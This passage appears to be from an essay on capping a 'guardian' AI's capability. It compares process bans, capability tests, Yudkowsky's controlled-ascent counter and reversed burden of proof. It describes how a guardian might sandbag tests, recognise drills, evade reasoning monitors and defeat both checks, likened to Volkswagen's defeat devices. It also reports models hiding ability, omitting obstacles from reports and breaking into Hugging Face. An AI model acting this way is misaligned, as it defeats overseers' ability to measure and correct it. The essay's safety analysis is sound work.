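Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model in which a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has. In the model, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips starts with no power to take anything and can improve only by switching on separate, specialised AIs. A research AI finds better ways to make paperclips, and a power AI gets better at seizing resources.

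Suppose the paperclip AI has 10 units of metal and makes one paperclip from each. If it spends 2 units on a research AI that doubles its output, it gets (10 − 2) × 2 = 16 paperclips. If it switches on a power AI, the power AI becomes stronger than the paperclip AI and takes all its metal to gain still more power. The paperclip AI therefore switches on only the research AI. It could tell the power AI to hand over what it seizes and then stop, but Gans expects the power AI to keep gathering power in case it needs more later.

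The result depends on the assumption that an AI can't improve without creating another AI with a different goal. Gans acknowledges that the danger would return if an AI could improve while committing itself to its original goals, and he leaves open whether it could. Salib also considers this a strong assumption. A guardian that takes notes or writes tools improves without creating another agent, so under the model it has no reason to stop.

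Even if the assumption held, the guardian could break its cap. Gans's AI holds back from acquiring power, but it freely switches on research AIs that make it better at its job. A capability cap is supposed to limit such improvement too. A guardian's job is to defeat rivals, so research that made it better at its job would also make it more powerful.

In the model, people also have a reason not to switch on a guardian. Gans says an agent faces a control problem when it activates an AI that is stronger than itself, has different interests, and wants more resources than the agent and everyone weaker than the agent hold. A guardian is stronger than its makers by design, so they have to rely on its goals.

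### A cap as insurance against imperfect goals

It is therefore hard to dismiss Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection that making a Nanny safe would take most of the work of Friendly AI. With a cap, the makers would not have to preserve the Nanny's goals through repeated redesigns. They would still have to state those goals correctly, get the Nanny to adopt them instead of something similar, and keep it willing to accept correction. The cap also adds the problem of wording it so that the Nanny has no reason to get around it.

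Goertzel rejects a stronger objection, that a Nanny would be harder to build than a self-improving AI that stays friendly. But he admits that nobody could specify the Nanny's goals perfectly, and that it might even misinterpret an instruction to stay open to the possibility that it has misinterpreted its goals. He would want people to have some experience of how such a system behaves before giving it much power.

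A cap could still help if the makers get only some of the guardian's goals right. If they get them all right, the guardian should grow only as much as people want, and if they get them all wrong, it may evade the cap. But Goertzel's list has seven goals, and a mistake in one needn't spoil the others. A guardian might misread its mandate to end the scarcity of housing and start replacing old cities with tower blocks, while still obeying its inhibition against becoming more intelligent. As Salib says, the danger from a misaligned system depends on what it can do, and people would have a better chance of stopping this one if it hadn't been growing for 50 years. The cap can also limit growth that the guardian has no reason to hide, such as the gradual build-up of notes.

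A cap could therefore work as insurance. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the guardian's goals are seriously wrong, and that they would then cause 100 units of harm without a cap and 20 with a working one. If the cap always holds, the expected harm falls from 10 units to 2. If half of the guardians with wrong goals find a way around it, the expected harm is 0.1 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 100) = 6 units, so the cap prevents 4 units of expected harm instead of 8.

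This protection leaves the makers with a weaker guardian. If a rival's victory would also do 100 units of harm, the cap is worth having only if it raises the chance of that victory by less than 4 percentage points.

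## Combining process bans with capability tests

The makers of a guardian AI can use both a capability test and a process monitor, and *A Narrow Path* already lists conditions of both kinds. The test might catch a guardian that improves by a route its makers forgot to ban, and the monitor might catch one that hides its ability in tests. The benefit of using both depends on what the makers do when the two checks disagree, and on whether the same guardian can get past both.

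### Controlled ascent

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) proposes an early hybrid called a "controlled ascent", a delay that gives programmers time to catch up with an AI that has suddenly begun to improve itself quickly. The delay is temporary because Yudkowsky thought a permanent one would probably be impossible to justify in any sensible goal system. It limits how far the AI can get ahead of its supervisors, but not how capable it can eventually become.

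His example is a primitive self-improving AI along the lines of Eurisko. A counter goes up by one whenever the AI creates or improves a heuristic (a rule of thumb for solving problems), successfully adjusts a parameter or makes a discovery. A normal day's work is 1,000 improvements. Programmers who have looked the system over press a switch to validate its recent improvements, and only the unvalidated ones count towards the limits:

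- At 10,000, the programmers get an early alert.
- At 50,000, the AI stops pursuing self-improvement and calls the programmers.
- At 51,000, it goes into stasis by saving its state and shutting down. The gap allows for learning that happens automatically.
- At 51,050, a separate piece of code shuts it down if it hasn't done so itself.

At the normal pace, the programmers could take a two-week holiday and come back to 14,000 improvements. If the AI sped up to 10,000 an hour, it would stop after five hours. The system checks the counter after every improvement, since an AI on a fast computer could improve a lot in an hour.

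The count is a poor proxy for capability because it gives every improvement the same weight. Suppose 50,000 parameter adjustments each make the AI 0.0001 per cent faster. Together they make it about 5 per cent faster and trigger the slowdown, while a single discovery that doubles its speed adds only one to the count. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the counter would miss a takeoff that came from better improvements instead of more of them. It would also miss an AI that reached general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. He still thought this simple version would provide 90 per cent of the possible benefit for 10 per cent of the effort, though he didn't derive those figures from anything.

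The switch is also easy to press. Yudkowsky would let interested programmers keep the system running at 10,000 improvements an hour by validating repeatedly, which leaves about a third of a second for each improvement. At that pace, they would be judging only whether the AI still looked all right. A capability test before each validation would give them something more definite to judge.

The counter might miss some improvements. Yudkowsky calls these "invisible self-improvements" and relies on the AI to report them. His more mature AI believes that too much growth without outside guidance could make it unfriendly, so it values further growth at −100 instead of +1,000 past 50,000 improvements, and at −10,000 past 51,000. An AI that understood the reason for the limit would look for improvements building up unnoticed and point them out to the programmers.

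Here the AI extends the limit to cases its makers missed, which is the reverse of the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem. But this works only if the AI already shares their purpose. Yudkowsky accepts that safeguards have to be cooperative beyond a certain point, and he worries that an AI that didn't know what the counter was for might remove it as a bug. If a guardian's goals were slightly wrong, its makers would need a combination that depends less on its help.

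### Tests as an alarm

The makers could keep a process ban as the main rule and use tests to check whether it is working. Suppose the guardian finds 60 of 100 staged projects on the day the makers approve it. They lock its weights, training code and scaffold, then repeat the drill unannounced every three months with new cases of similar difficulty. If the guardian hasn't changed, the difference between two drill scores will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7 points. The makers set the alarm at 75 projects found, which an unchanged guardian would reach about once in 50 drills, or every 12 or 13 years.

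When the alarm goes off, they suspend the guardian, compare its files with the sealed originals and search the logs. They might discover that it had been learning how to search from an approved kind of note. They would then delete those notes from a copy of the guardian and run the drill again on the copy. If the copy scored about 60, they would know how the guardian had improved and could add that kind of note to the ban. If it still scored 75, something else had changed, and the guardian would stay suspended.

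With this approach, nobody has to decide which score is dangerous, because the makers are only looking for a rise. They do have to compare each result with the original 60, since updating the baseline every year would let the guardian's score rise slowly without triggering the alarm. If the guardian learns to hide its gains, it will keep scoring 60, and the makers will have only the process ban left.

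### Changes that trigger a test

They could instead make the capability threshold the main rule and use the process log to decide when to test. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works roughly like this. It requires a new assessment when a change in how people use a model means the old report no longer reasonably applies, for example if the company lets users train the model further. The company also reassesses its tests as elicitation techniques improve, so if somebody else invents a better scaffold, that could be a reason to test a model that hasn't changed.

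For a guardian, the procedure might go as follows:

1. The makers list the changes that require a test, such as a new tool, more chips or a new kind of record.
2. When someone proposes one of these changes, engineers apply it to an isolated copy.
3. Testers look for the copy's best score, using the strongest elicitation they have.
4. If the score is below the limit by the required margin, the makers install the change. Otherwise they reject it.

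Leaving a process off this list does less damage than leaving it off a ban, provided the makers also test on fixed dates. The omission then only delays a test, whereas omitting the process from a ban permits the improvement indefinitely.

Small changes are harder to handle. If each one makes the guardian 1 per cent more capable, 70 of them double its capability, though perhaps none looked important enough to test. Yudkowsky's counter would be quite useful here, because the makers could require a test after every 20 small changes, when the gain would be about 22 per cent. The crudeness of the count would matter much less, because it would only determine when to test the guardian's capability.

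### Treating doubt as a breach

Under an ordinary threshold, a guardian passes unless testers prove it is over the limit, so weak tests work in its favour. The makers could reverse the burden of proof by counting a failure to show compliance as a breach. Suppose the limit is 80 and the testers' best estimate is 70, with a plausible range from 55 to 90. The guardian passes under the ordinary rule but fails under the reversed one. GPT-5.6 Sol would also have breached the imagined 24-hour cap, even by METR's lowest estimate. Since poor tests produce wide ranges, the makers would have a reason to improve the tests.

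OpenAI did something similar with its model Astra. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached its Critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severities in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had been running the relevant evaluations for only a few days. Without waiting for proof, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and monitored every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

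Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Astra was one reason, and another was that in July other OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber test. OpenAI also reversed the burden of proof for individual alarms, so staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. The company estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it covered.

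By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. *Path to Astra* reports that the model got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, the company built a second test from 20 recent ones, and Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it also broke out of a protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. If OpenAI had waited for this evidence, its precautions would have started 25 days later. Acting early was clearly worthwhile here, though one case can't establish how often such early doubts turn out to be right.

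The threshold led to stronger protection around Astra but did not make the model less capable. OpenAI judged that its safeguards satisfied the framework, restarted the large training run on 28 August and prepared to release the model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features. Under a capability cap, the same doubt would mean suspending the guardian until its makers could weaken it or show that it was below the limit.

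OpenAI has since made this kind of rule more routine. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which the company published in November, describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. If nobody can show that the protections are sufficient, the model does not advance.

A guardian might never pass such a review. When a system may be sandbagging, OpenAI's framework recommends finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or assuming a conservative upper bound on the system's ability. If people can't follow the guardian's reasoning, the only bound they can defend may be higher than any limit they would accept, and the rule would then forbid switching the guardian on. That could be the right decision, but it would leave the rivals unguarded.

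Once the guardian was running, rivals could also exploit the rule by forging evidence of a secret upgrade, which might force the makers to suspend the guardian while they investigated. The makers could reduce this danger by keeping in reserve a weaker guardian whose limits they had already verified.

### One guardian can defeat both checks

Using both a process ban and a capability test is much better than using one if they miss different systems, but they may miss the same ones. The invented figures in the table below describe systems that have all exceeded their caps. Half use only listed processes and don't hide their ability, while the rest often use unlisted processes and hide what they can do.

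| Systems | Process monitor misses | Tests miss | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed processes, no hiding | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Often unlisted routes, hiding | 62% | 70% | 43.4% |
| Average | 33.5% | 45% | 22.2% |

Someone who knew only the averages for the two checks might multiply them and get 0.335 × 0.45, or about 15 per cent. The true figure is 22 per cent. (Within each half, the example treats the two checks as independent.)

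For example, out of 1,000 systems, the process monitor misses 25 of the open ones and 310 of the hiding ones, 335 in all. Because most of those 335 are hiding, the tests do much worse on them. They miss 5 of the open ones and 217 of the hiding ones, which is 222 of the 335, or 66 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for a typical system.

The extra 7 percentage points come from

¼ × (0.62 − 0.05) × (0.70 − 0.20) ≈ 0.07.

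This would be zero if either check worked equally well on both halves, and negative if each check were strong where the other was weak. Suppose the tests missed 20 per cent of the hiding systems and 70 per cent of the open ones. Their average miss rate would still be 45 per cent, but only about 8 per cent of systems would escape both checks. The makers should therefore look for checks with different weaknesses. For example, metering a guardian's electricity and reading its written reasoning probably share fewer weaknesses than two tests that both depend on the guardian trying hard.

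Even in the bad case, the second check helps, because the process monitor alone would miss 33.5 per cent. But improving either check on open systems would help very little. Five fewer systems would escape if the monitor caught every open system, compared with 35 fewer if it missed 52 per cent of the hiding systems instead of 62 per cent.

The makers may not know which case they are in. If they tested their checks only on systems that didn't hide, they would conclude that 1 per cent escape both.

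Limited evidence suggests that the two weaknesses can grow together. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz reviews OpenAI's findings on an upgrade of Astra from November 2026. The upgraded model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Two versions of one model don't establish a general pattern, and Mowshowitz accepts that, for now, monitors that see both reasoning and actions can catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. He also suspects the model held back on some biological tests. OpenAI found little progress in its own biological tests, while one outside evaluator found large improvements.

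### Rules about means and ends

Regulators have long had to choose between the same two kinds of rule. A design standard requires a firm to use a particular method, while a performance standard requires a result and lets the firm choose the method. According to the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, well-written performance standards are often more effective and efficient because of this flexibility. It adds that few regulations are purely one or the other.

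In *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, the regulation scholars Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash draw lessons from two diesel engine scandals. The first involved American trucks in the 1990s. As The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* explains, a laboratory measured each engine's emissions at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque and averaged the results. The engines passed, but after a while on the road, their computers allegedly changed the fuel mix to make the engines more responsive. The US Environmental Protection Agency sued in 1998, and the manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million.

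Volkswagen's cars also passed their emissions tests in the laboratory. AEI's *The Volkswagen Emissions Scandal and the Urge for Collective Punishment* describes a trap that controlled nitrogen oxides during the test and software that defeated the controls on the road. Resources' *Measuring Fuel Economy and Emissions* notes that some of the company's engines couldn't meet the US limits without losing performance, which gave it a clear motive. It evaded the standard for seven years and then faced a $14.7 billion judgment. A guardian that scores 75 on a drill but finds 90 per cent of real projects would be evading its cap in much the same way.

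In the Volkswagen case, regulators had a process ban as well as a performance standard. US law already banned "defeat devices", meaning parts or software that weaken emission controls in normal driving. Volkswagen used the same software to evade both rules. It kept the exhaust clean during the test, so the results gave inspectors no reason to search for a device. Measurements of cars on the road eventually showed that they polluted more than they did in the test.

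A rule about results works best when inspectors can measure the result in normal use and correct a failure before it does too much damage. Banning a process works better when the process is easy to see and closely tied to the harm. Governments can ban asbestos immediately, for example, whereas the diseases it causes take decades to appear. For a guardian, these criteria favour banning retraining, which is fairly visible and can change a great deal at once, and testing the effects of notes, which are written constantly and are mostly harmless.

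AEI points out that when diesel vehicles emit more on the road than in tests, the manufacturer hasn't necessarily cheated. Similarly, a guardian might do better at work than in the drill simply because the real projects were easier to find.

The comparison fails in several important ways. A car gives off exhaust whenever someone drives it, so a roadside sensor will detect the excess, but a guardian can keep an ability unused until the one time it matters. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised the test, so investigators could read the code and question the engineers. A guardian could learn to hide its abilities without anyone having programmed it to. Regulators could also punish Volkswagen and take its cars off the road after seven years of violations. A fine would deter a guardian's makers but not necessarily the guardian, and seven years might be far too long to leave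 it over its limit.

### Authorising an upgrade

A fixed cap may eventually leave the guardian weaker than its rivals, so its makers need a way to upgrade it deliberately. How they can do this depends on whether the cap is defined by forbidden processes or forbidden results.

| Cap | What the makers authorise | What remains open | What they must check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process ban | One exception, such as a single training run | How capable the result will be | New fingerprints, closed access to the training code, no leftover copies |
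| Capability threshold | A higher limit | Which method the guardian uses to reach it | The best score under every permitted elicitation, and a new margin |
| Both | One training run and a new limit | Abilities that the tests don't cover | All of the above, plus goals and acceptance of correction |

With only a process ban, the makers might approve a training run to raise a guardian's capability from 70 to 80 and get 120 without anyone breaking a rule. If they relied only on a threshold and raised it to 80, the guardian could get there by building successors or rewriting its own scaffold. With both, engineers would train an isolated copy, test it against the new limit and put it in charge only if it passed. They would keep the old version as a fallback.

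The makers would have to repeat nearly all of their safety checks, because evidence about the old system may not apply to the new one. A better model can gain much more from the same tools and notes, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in the evolved Darwin Gödel Machine agent. Probes fitted to the old network may not work on the new one, and the new guardian may recognize a drill that fooled the old one.

OpenAI's November upgrade changed several properties that a test of cyber skills alone would have missed. According to Mowshowitz's review, GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first released model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement. The company also had to adjust what the model would refuse, because users could more easily talk it into fulfilling harmful requests, and the model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

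OpenAI's framework has a rule for responding to pressure from rivals, although it covers safeguards, not capability. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that relaxing them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. A guardian's makers could adopt similar conditions for raising its capability limit, using evidence about the rival that doesn't come from the guardian. They would still need to agree on how far the limit may rise, since a rule to stay ahead of the strongest rival sets no maximum.

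The makers may also not have an acceptable upgrade ready when they need it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope. The company released GPT-6.2 nearly two months later. Suppose a guardian needs a lead of 20 points, its strongest rival gains 10 points a year, and each attempt at an upgrade takes six months and has a 50 per cent chance of passing. Three attempts give the makers an 87.5 per cent chance of success (1 − 0.5³), but they take up to 18 months, during which the rival gains 15 points, so the makers would have to start while the guardian's lead was still 35 points.
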